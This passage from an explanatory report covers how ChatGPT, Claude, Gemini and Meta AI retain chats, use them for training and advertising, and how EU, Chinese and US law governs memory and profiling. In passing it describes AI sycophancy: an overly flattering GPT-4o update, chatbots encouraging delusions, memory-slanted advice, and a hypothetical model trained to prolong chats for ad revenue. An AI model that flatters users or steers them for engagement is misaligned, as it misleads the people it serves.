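The companies may also keep copies that the founder cannot see. The table gives the main retention periods for personal accounts. The Claude figures for training and flagged chats date from August 2025, and the others from late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
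| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Removal begins at once, but chats that reviewers have seen stay |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours, rising to around two months |
| Longer periods | When security or the law requires it | Up to five years if the user allows training; up to two years for flagged chats | Up to three years for reviewed chats |

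Google's three-year retention period applies to chats that human reviewers have read. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google separates the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors, so it can't find and delete a particular person's chats afterwards. Removing the account link protects the founder's name, but the text may still identify them, because probably few people in a given town have epilepsy and are starting a meal-kit company.

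TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a warning its writer saw on opening Gemini: "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI". The warning included instructions for stopping this for future chats. But users can't withdraw a copy that a reviewer has already seen, such as a chat that mentions a diagnosis.

Switching off saved activity doesn't stop all human review. In October, Google said that reviewers could still read chats held with the setting off, as well as temporary chats, to protect the company, its users and the public. If users with activity switched off sent feedback on an answer, Google also collected up to the last 24 hours of their chats and could use them to improve its models. Feedback about a recipe in the evening might therefore have included that morning's conversation about epilepsy. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three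 years.

Google is phasing out the 72-hour retention period for temporary chats. In November 2026, it announced that it would keep chats held with history turned off on its servers for around two months, and *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the same applies to temporary chats. The change covers future chats and was due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks, so some people may still have had the shorter period in early December. Dellinger's *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026) found that Gemini's settings still listed 72 hours on 17 November.

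Google says it keeps temporary chats longer to protect users and Gemini as AI systems become more capable. Longer retention can help a company spot misuse that develops over weeks. But Google declined to tell Dellinger why it needed about 20 times as long as before, and OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep temporary chats for half as long as Google now does. A temporary chat still keeps the diagnosis out of Gemini's memory, but Google no longer deletes the text within days.

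### When a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A court can override the retention period a company promises. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting conversations. People who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

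On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted. This included chats that users had chosen to delete and temporary chats that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The order made no exception for deletions that privacy law might require, such as those under Europe's right to erasure.

The order suspended normal deletion for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including temporary chats, and for developers who used OpenAI's models without an agreement that nothing would be stored. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

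OpenAI objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy commitments, but lost. It kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and it didn't automatically give the chats to the newspaper. It also didn't restore them to users' histories or to ChatGPT's memory. If the founder had deleted a chat about epilepsy that June, the chat would not have influenced later answers, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for a lawsuit that didn't involve the founder.

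The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved on 9 October. OpenAI then returned to its usual 30-day deletion schedule. It still had to keep the data it had already stored under the order, mostly from April to September 2025, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

Any company that keeps conversations can face such an order, and a privacy setting doesn't protect against it. The surest defence is to leave out the identifying detail. The founder can ask "What are the rules on driving with epilepsy?" instead of "I have epilepsy. Can I drive?" and get the same legal information.

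### Switching off training

Deleting a chat also doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already been trained on it. The risk from one chat is probably small, since models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, and companies try to filter out personal details. But users can't check whether a particular chat was included or ask for a model trained without it.

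In ChatGPT, the model training setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". It is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro, and off for business plans. Turning it off affects new conversations but leaves memory and chat history working. Even with the setting off, rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may give OpenAI permission to train on the whole conversation.

Anthropic didn't train Claude on ordinary consumer chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked Free, Pro and Max users to choose in a pop-up with the training switch already on, so people who clicked through quickly could agree without noticing. If users allow training, Anthropic can also keep their new and resumed chats for up to five years in a form it separates from their accounts. The 30-day period after deletion still applies to users who refuse. Anthropic promised not to use deleted chats in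 future training, so deleting the epilepsy chat promptly still helps.

For the founder, the best time to look at these settings is before the first sensitive conversation.

### What Google separated in November 2026

For a long time, Gemini users had no such choice, because the Keep Activity setting, which was on by default for adults, tied chat history to training. A paying subscriber complained in *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, that people doing confidential work had to give up either their privacy or their chat history, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI let users keep both.

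As of July 2026, users who turned off Keep Activity lost both their history and Gemini's access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube. If they later turned the setting back on, Gemini regained access to the apps they had connected before. Someone who had turned it off to stop Gemini reading their medical emails could therefore restore that access when they only wanted their history back.

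On 16 November, Google announced new settings that let users keep their Gemini chat history "while opting out of generative AI model training", according to the announcement as quoted by Dellinger. Users can still choose how long Google keeps their history and delete it manually.

Reports disagree about the defaults. McNeal writes that history and training both start switched off. Сизов (2026) writes in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* that both settings start off for people who had already turned Keep Activity off, while everyone else keeps their history on and can decide separately about training. Сизов's account is more plausible, because McNeal's would mean that Google stopped saving history for most of its users. However, it leaves unclear whether training starts on or off for that larger group.

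Once the update arrives, users can check their training settings under Settings > History. McNeal lists one box for "Chat content including text & uploads" and another for audio, videos and shared screens. Users who want history without training can leave both boxes empty.

Leaving the box unchecked has limited effect. In October, before the update, Google said that Gemini's settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. The new choice also doesn't cover Google Search, which has its own history. *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that a similar switch for Search is coming.

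### Ads in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company another reason to remember what its users care about. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would match ads in ChatGPT to the subject of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. If a founder planning a meal business asks how to keep food cold during delivery, ChatGPT can show an ad for insulated boxes. It may also show ads for kitchens or business loans based on past chats about the plan.

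Turning off ad personalization stops ChatGPT from using past chats and memory to choose ads, but ads can still relate to the current conversation. OpenAI also lets users delete the data it holds for advertising, which is separate from deleting chats or memories. In February, Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, and the Plus and Pro plans had no ads.

OpenAI promised that advertisers would not see users' conversations and would get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so the chat about epilepsy should show no ads. It isn't clear that this exclusion covers the founder's question about resigning from a job.

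### Ads based on Meta AI chats

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to choose ads and posts on its social networks. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the launch. Elsewhere, it gave users no setting to turn this off, though they can adjust the topics of the ads they see.

Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects for advertising. That should exclude the founder's diagnosis, but related topics may be hard to classify. For example, some people with epilepsy follow a ketogenic diet, and a request for ketogenic recipes could be classified as an interest in cooking.

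Meta AI also uses interests inferred from ads and posts. A user's enthusiasm for start-ups can lead to more ads about start-ups, and clicking on those ads may strengthen the inferred interest that Meta AI uses. Meta hasn't shown how often this happens or how much it changes the answers.

### Google Search is not the Gemini app

Google's policy change of October 2026 concerns Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation. The change is easy to misread because Gemini has a feature with the same name. In AI Mode, Personal Intelligence can draw on Gmail and Photos, for example to find a user's tyre size in an old email.

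Google used to promise unconditionally not to show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. On 16 October it added an exception for users who "choose to make data from these services available" to Google services that support personalized ads. *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026) explains that when people use AI Mode with Personal Intelligence on, signals from those interactions may now affect the ads they see.

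Google replies that it still doesn't scan inboxes or photo libraries directly to choose ads, and that it doesn't share this data with other companies. Its privacy policy rules out personalized ads based on health, and the connection is optional. But someone who connected Gmail to look up a booking may not have thought of that as permission for advertising, and Shah doubts that most people would have agreed if Google had asked.

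To disconnect Gmail and Photos from Search, users go to their Google Account and open Data & privacy > Personalization settings > Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services. They then choose Connected Content Apps under Additional Personal Intelligence and disconnect Google Workspace and Google Photos. Google warns at this point that it can still use data it has already collected for ads. Users have to delete that data separately in their Search Services History.

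These steps do not remove the Gemini app's separate connection to Gmail and Photos. In October 2026, Google stated that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users clearly if that changed. The founder could therefore ask the Gemini app about an email on the rent increase without the chat affecting ads, while asking the same question in AI Mode might affect them. However, information that Gemini passes to another Google service falls under that service's rules.

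### Why ads matter for an independent answer

Anthropic argued against advertising in February 2026, when it announced that Claude would stay free of ads. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look into stress, habits or the bedroom, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic promised to explain its reasons if it later changed this policy.

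OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's replies, labels them, and doesn't let them influence what the model writes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called Anthropic's television commercials about ads in AI assistants dishonest and argued that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. That access is a real benefit to someone like a founder living on eight months of savings, who may need the free version.

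There is no good public evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers. Users can turn ads off on the Free plan, so a tester could reasonably test for this by asking the same questions with and without ads on that plan. This would be fairer than comparing Free with Plus, where the models and limits may differ. But it could miss a slower effect. If a company trained its models to keep people chatting because longer conversations bring in more ad revenue, the answers would change for everyone, including users who see no ads.

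An ad can also influence the founder even if the answer stays the same. Suppose ChatGPT gives a balanced reply about resigning and shows an ad below it for a service that sets up new companies in a day. If memory of the founder's ambitions helped select the ad, the profile has affected what the founder reads while deciding. A paired test that scores only the assistant's answers would not detect this effect.

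Companies that sell subscriptions also face pressure to please users. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering advice, and this preference benefits any company that needs customers to renew. OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update nine months before it showed its first ad in ChatGPT.

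## What the law requires of defaults and disclosure

Chinese regulations already require companies to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. A similar EU duty will apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, though it is unclear how much of a chatbot's answers the duty will cover. Most of the other law that applies to assistants in December 2026 is privacy law, which limits what information about a person a company may keep and use but rarely addresses whether the resulting answers are fair.

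### Defaults under the GDPR

Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a rule for defaults, and the UK kept almost the same text after leaving the EU. Under the wording in ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor*, companies must, by default, process only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they store it and who can see it. European guidance on the Romanian regulator's website, dataprotection.ro, adds that companies must design default settings with data protection in mind.

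Whether memory may be on by default depends on how a company defines its purpose. A year of chats isn't necessary to answer a question about food companies, but it is necessary to provide an assistant that gets to know its user. A regulator could object that such a broad purpose would justify almost any collection. The objection is strong for factual questions and weaker for a product that people choose because it remembers them. No authority appears to have settled the question for assistant memory.

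A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, and the basis it chooses affects the user's rights. Users can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" instead, users can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

Users' rights of access, correction and erasure cover what an assistant concluded about them as well as what they typed. The right to portability, which lets users take their data to another company, covers data they provided but, according to European regulators, not conclusions drawn from that data. The founder could therefore demand to see the conclusion "is a natural entrepreneur" and dispute it, but couldn't insist on receiving it in a form that another assistant can read.

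Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive subjects. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception for a commercial assistant is explicit consent. Claude's default of leaving these subjects out of memory fits this rule more easily than the defaults of ChatGPT and Gemini.

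These rights don't extend to the assistant's answer itself. If memory leads an assistant to understate how often food companies fail, the founder can't use the GDPR to correct the figure, because it isn't personal data. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but an assistant that advises the founder to resign leaves that decision to them.

### Google's consent for Gemini's Memory

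Under EU and UK law, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's Memory, yet it launched the setting in the UK "on by default". The heise online article *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reported the same default for the European Economic Area.

Under the GDPR, consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a pre-ticked cookie box in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. A setting that was already on before the user agreed to anything would not count as consent. PPC Land (2026) concludes from Google's announcement that UK users who never review their settings will have Memory active without having taken a clear affirmative action. The article doesn't describe testing this with a new account.

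The mention of consent is probably not left over from older terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Google added Memory to the consent clause on 29 April 2026, the day it announced the UK launch. In the same update, it removed a statement that Gemini used past chats to personalize answers only outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

Neither Google's explanation of its legal bases nor the UK launch post describes how Google collects this consent. Google may show European users a screen before Memory first runs, in which case "on by default" would describe the setting after they accept. Their consent could be valid if the screen explained Memory clearly and offered a real choice. A general "Continue" button under a long notice would be a much weaker basis for consent.

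Google may also rely on more than one legal basis. Under legitimate interests, it lists using "your past conversations" to give more relevant answers, which sounds much like Memory. It doesn't explain how the two differ. If they are separate, a user who withdraws consent to Memory may also have to object to the other use.

If Google also relies on consent when Memory uses sensitive details, that consent must be explicit. A general agreement to remember conversations may not cover information about the founder's epilepsy.

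A recording of what a new European user sees would do much to settle whether the default is lawful. Without such evidence, there is no basis for calling it unlawful. The GDPR requires Google to be able to prove that people consented. Users who don't remember agreeing can turn Memory off and ask Google when and how it obtained their consent. Google accepts objections and requests to correct personal data through its Help Centre, or through "Report legal issue" in the menu below a Gemini answer.

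### A European right to an option without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, comes closer to what the founder wants. Under Article 38, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, very large platforms and search engines must give each of their recommender systems at least one option "which is not based on profiling". A service can count as very large once it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

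The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December ChatGPT users can't yet rely on Article 38.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as chat. OpenAI reports 159.1 million EU users of the search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations don't involve a search. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging.

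The legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible, partly because the DSA lets a search engine present its results in any format. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users. Google Search was already designated, so the duty may apply to its AI Mode before it applies to the separate Gemini app. Meta AI runs inside other designated services, such as WhatsApp, but that alone doesn't settle whether the assistant is covered.

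Amazon asked the EU courts to annul its designation or, failing that, to exempt it from the duty to offer an option without profiling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025). The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025.

### Is a chatbot's answer a recommendation?

The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests, health, behaviour or economic situation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that ChatGPT's use of memory to shape answers should count as profiling. A summary that describes the founder as a born entrepreneur fits the definition well, but a saved instruction to use metric units fits it less well because it hardly evaluates the user.

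It is harder to say whether ChatGPT's answers come from a recommender system. The DSA defines one as an automated system that suggests specific information to users or determines its order or prominence, including in response to a search. The definition mentions only online platforms, but Article 38 also names search engines, so excluding search engines from the duty would leave their mention in that article without effect.

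Suppose the founder asks ChatGPT to find courses on running a food business. An algorithm chooses which pages to fetch and link to, much as an ordinary search engine does. If the founder asks how often food companies fail, ChatGPT may also search, but it combines the results into a paragraph. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that such an answer has no ranked list and makes it less obvious what the system prioritized. If the founder asks "Should I leave my job to start a business?", ChatGPT may not search at all, and it is hard to identify anything it has recommended in the DSA's sense.

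Article 38 therefore probably covers the choice of web sources, including searches that ChatGPT words using remembered details. It is unclear whether it covers the text ChatGPT writes from those sources, and it is least likely to cover advice written without a search. Yet much of the harm that stored opinions and self-images caused in the experiments was in personal advice.

Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that turning memory off and using a temporary chat in ChatGPT could satisfy the duty. As of late 2026, the chat would have to be an Unpersonalized one. But a user can reveal their job, health and politics within one conversation, and ChatGPT uses those details in its later replies. A strict reading of the definition of profiling could include this. A chatbot that ignored everything the user had just written would be useless, so a sensible reading would bar only the use of information from outside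 the conversation. ChatGPT's safety summaries come from outside the conversation and assess the risk of a user's behaviour, so regulators may have to decide whether an option meant to be free of profiling can use them.

The DSA may also let OpenAI keep the option somewhere inconvenient, even though ChatGPT users could have a right to it. Article 27 requires online platforms that offer several options to put the choice within easy reach of where they rank the information. But it is addressed to platforms, and Freshfields, another law firm, advises that the article's requirement to explain recommender systems in the terms and conditions doesn't apply to search engines.

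### Risk assessments and outside researchers

Other parts of the DSA may do more than Article 38 to address slanted answers. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this gives regulators a way to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the assessment must include, even though the designation is based on search.

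A risk assessment concerns the whole service, so it won't entitle the founder to a second answer about meal kits. It could still require OpenAI to check whether memory makes political explanations more one-sided across millions of users. Independent auditors would review the assessment every year, though OpenAI chooses them.

Approved researchers will also be able to request data for studying such risks. Data on how users' actual profiles change the answers they get would be better evidence than experiments with invented profiles, provided researchers can obtain it without exposing private chats. Mast warns that some DSA rules fit chatbots imperfectly because lawmakers designed them for services that distribute other people's content.

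The DSA also covers advertising. OpenAI must publish a repository of the ads it runs, including the main parameters for any ad aimed at particular groups. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants these hints published because they would show whether a company had asked to advertise in conversations where people describe symptoms. OpenAI could reply that the hints describe conversations, not groups of people.

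### Manipulation and disclosure in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2025. The transparency duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. For products on the market before 2 August, the marking duty began only on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The delay didn't apply to the other transparency duties, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

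A company can meet all of these duties without telling the founder that an answer drew on their profile. The label identifies the text as machine-generated, which the founder already knows.

Article 5 deals with influence more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, a threshold noted in Osborne Clarke's overview of EU rules on personalization.

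This threshold probably excludes most flattery. A reply that makes the founder a little too confident is hard to describe as a manipulative technique, and its connection to any later loss is weak. A much clearer case would be an assistant that used its memory of someone's desperate need for money to push them into a ruinous loan. The conversations in which chatbots encouraged delusions fall between the two. The harm could be severe, but a regulator would still have to show that the system had manipulated the user or exploited a vulnerability.

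### The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would bring EU rules against unfair commercial practices into a single regulation. Parliament and the governments of the member states have not agreed on a text, so the act is not yet binding. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the parts of the act closest to personalization include Article 10, which would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would cover any trader with an online interface, presumably including the companies behind Claude and Gemini. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide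 annual turnover for the most serious cross-border infringements.

The ban seems best suited to confusing controls, such as a memory setting that is easy to turn on and hard to turn off. It might also apply to an assistant that used the founder's hopes to sell them a business loan, if courts treated the conversation as part of the interface. It is less likely to apply to advice about whether to resign, because that involves no obvious purchase.

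The proposal also restricts personalized advertising aimed at minors, ads that use sensitive data, and harmful personalized prices for minors and vulnerable people. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't include it.

Another pending law, the Digital Omnibus, could change the GDPR itself. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that this package of amendments to EU digital laws still had to pass through the legislative process. The package is separate from the omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act's deadlines and entered into force on 27 July. In *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, Duball (2026) reported that Michael McGrath, the Commissioner for consumer protection, was still discussing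 the GDPR package as a proposal on 23 November.

### China's right to switch off personal recommendations

China's rules on algorithmic recommendations took effect on 1 March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendations, which the provider must then stop at once. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags about themselves that the system uses.

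China's rules on algorithmic recommendation fit chatbots better than Article 38 of the DSA does, because their definition includes technology that generates or synthesizes content and doesn't depend on a ranked list. The right to delete tags resembles the item-by-item editing that some assistants offer, although a written summary of someone's hopes is harder to divide into tags. The text of the rules doesn't show how well companies follow them.

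The draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered both what human-like AI services tell users and how they handle users' data. These services are products that imitate a personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. It also required them to let users delete chat data and to get separate consent before training models on users' interactions. An assistant that only helps with spreadsheets would probably fall outside these rules, while a chatbot that acts as a supportive friend might fall within them.

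### United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete personal information held by larger businesses, and to limit some uses of sensitive information. It counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends, which describes an assistant's memory well. But the right to deletion covers information the business collected from the person, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover the company's own inferences.

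California has also adopted rules on automated decision-making, which apply to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. The rules could cover an employer that used software to reject the founder's job application, but normally wouldn't cover an assistant that advises the founder to leave a job.

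A separate California law, SB 243, has governed companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and memory makes such a relationship much easier to sustain. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so whether it covers a general assistant can depend on what the assistant can do and how its maker offers it. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law gives adults no right to switch memory off.

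The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could hold companies to their descriptions of their controls. If a company promised that a private chat didn't read memory, but the chat did, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. It would have a weaker case against a temporary chat that reads memory but is clearly labelled "Personalized".

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned leading AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs could violate state laws. The letter shows that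 some US officials see flattery as a consumer protection problem, though it isn't a court ruling.

Proposals in Congress have concentrated on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would keep minors from using AI companions and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It would affect memory only indirectly, by regulating products that build a relationship with their users, and it would not entitle adults to unpersonalized answers.

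### What data protection authorities have enforced

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been the most active against assistants. It made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for several weeks in 2023 and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. Its objections included the legal basis for training on personal data, a lack of transparency and inadequate age checks. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the decision alone is weak support for a wider rule. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for processing personal data, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks.

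Regulators have also acted on training and market access. In early 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and South Korea had new downloads of the app suspended while DeepSeek addressed privacy problems. In April 2025 Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok.

None of these cases was decided on whether a remembered profile had changed an answer, but data protection authorities can still influence answers indirectly. If one ruled that memory must be off until the user agrees, many people who never open their settings would get answers that don't use a stored profile, though the ruling would not reduce flattery for users who agreed.

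### Rules about data and rules about answers

The table separates rules that control the user's data from those that could limit how a profile slants an answer.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Does it reach the slant of an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | In force | Protective defaults, a legal basis, and rights of access, correction and erasure | Only indirectly, by limiting or correcting the profile |
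| DSA, Article 38 | In force; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 | An option not based on profiling | Probably for the choice of sources; uncertain for the text |
| DSA, risk assessment | In force; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 | Assessment and reduction of risks, with audits | Possibly, across the whole service |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerabilities | Yes, but only if significant harm occurs or is likely |
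| AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026; marking for older systems since 2 December | Disclosure of AI and marking of its output | No |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | No manipulative interfaces | Possibly, when the answer affects a purchase |
| China's recommendation rules | In force since March 2022 | An option that ignores personal characteristics, or an off switch; deletion of tags | Yes, by removing the profile |
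| China's rules on human-like AI | Described here from the December 2025 draft | No manipulation into unreasonable decisions; deletion of chats | Yes, for services that fall under them |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | In force | Rights to see, correct and delete personal information | Only indirectly |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of AI and a protocol for suicidal thoughts | Only in a crisis |
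| FTC Act | In force | No unfair or deceptive practices | Mainly if a company misdescribes its controls or answers |

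## Rules that companies and regulators could adopt

The law gives the founder several ways to see, correct or delete a profile, but hardly any way to demand an answer that ignores it. Consumer groups, think tanks and members of the US Congress have proposed rules that would go further, and the experiments on memory suggest a few more. Some of these rules would be easy for companies to adopt, because at least one assistant already works that way, but others would take away something that many users want.

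### Memory off until the user chooses it

None of the companies appears to publish how many users change their memory settings, but research on other products suggests that few do. Gross and Acquisti studied the Facebook profiles of more than 4,000 Carnegie Mellon students in 2005 and found that only about 1% had restricted who could find them in a search. In a 2002 experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 48% of people who filled in an online health survey agreed to hear about further surveys when they had to tick a box to agree, while 96% stayed on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse. Part of that gap came from the wording. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had a large effect on average, though its size varied considerably between studies.

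Whoever sets the default largely decides how many people have a profile. *Privacy in an AI Era*, an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues for opt-in, meaning that companies should collect nothing until a person makes an affirmative choice. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) applies a similar principle to assistants. It is a model bill for legislatures, written by staff at three US advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Under the bill, a company could use personal data beyond the user's own input to shape an answer only if the user had consented and the use was necessary to fulfill an express request. The option to refuse would have to be as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps, and silence would not count as consent.

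More than 70 organizations have endorsed the model bill, according to EPIC, and legislators have introduced it in several states. A federal version followed in July, as reported in MLex's *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'* (2026).

Under the model bill, an assistant could search old chats without asking. The bill defines input as information that a user provides to a chatbot, with no time limit, so a message the founder typed in March may still count as input in December. Limiting "input" to the current conversation would close this gap. The bill counts inferences as personal data, so it would require consent for the stored conclusion "is a natural entrepreneur" and for the interests that Meta infers from Instagram.

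*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the main opposing case, arguing that policy should target harmful outcomes such as fraud and deception and leave features such as memory and inference alone. Having memory on by default probably serves most people in most chats, since a remembered allergy helps every week, while a flattering verdict on a business plan may come up once a year. Turning memory off by default would also exclude people who would happily have agreed to it if asked. Carroll and colleagues found in 2009 that enrolment in a US employer's pension plan was 28 percentage points higher when new staff had to state whether they wanted to join than when they had to sign up unprompted.

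That result favours asking everyone at the start, with neither answer selected in advance. The company would have to add one screen, and some people would stop using memory. The protection would be modest, because people agree to such requests for little in return. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied the preferences of 1,200 people and found them twice as likely to share sensitive chatbot memory data when offered 40 cents. A question at the start would at least ensure that people know a profile exists.

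Of all the proposals, this one is the easiest to check. A regulator opens a new account in each country and records the screens.

### No stored politics or religion without opt-in

One possible rule would keep sensitive subjects out of an assistant's memory unless the user includes them. Claude already does this, so the rule is workable. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the US think tank New America, proposes a milder rule under which assistants would, by default, keep sensitive information such as health and financial details only for a limited time. Users would have a clear way to opt in to longer storage.

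The evidence for excluding politics comes mainly from the political explanations in the student study. People increasingly get news from assistants, partly because they trust them to be neutral. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes interviews in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly for that reason. But it notes that no study had directly tested the effect of personalization on how assistants present news.

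An opt-in rule would still let people choose a slant. Altman has said that ChatGPT should start from a middle position and that users should be able to move it far from there. A religious user who wants advice that takes their faith into account could turn the setting on.

The rule doesn't stop an assistant from guessing what it hasn't stored. It can infer a user's politics or religion from a mention of a gun club, a union meeting or choir practice on Sundays. Excluding every such clue would remove much of what makes memory useful. A rule about storage also can't let an assistant consider identity for some questions but not others. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, gives the example of people who want an assistant to respect their culture's food but don't want different job recommendations because of their culture.

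Testers can easily check whether an assistant retains political views that a user states. They tell the assistant how they vote from a new account, then look for that information in the memory list and the data export, and ask about it in another chat. Checking whether the assistant guesses views the user hasn't stated requires a paired test with different profiles.

### Stricter defaults for minors

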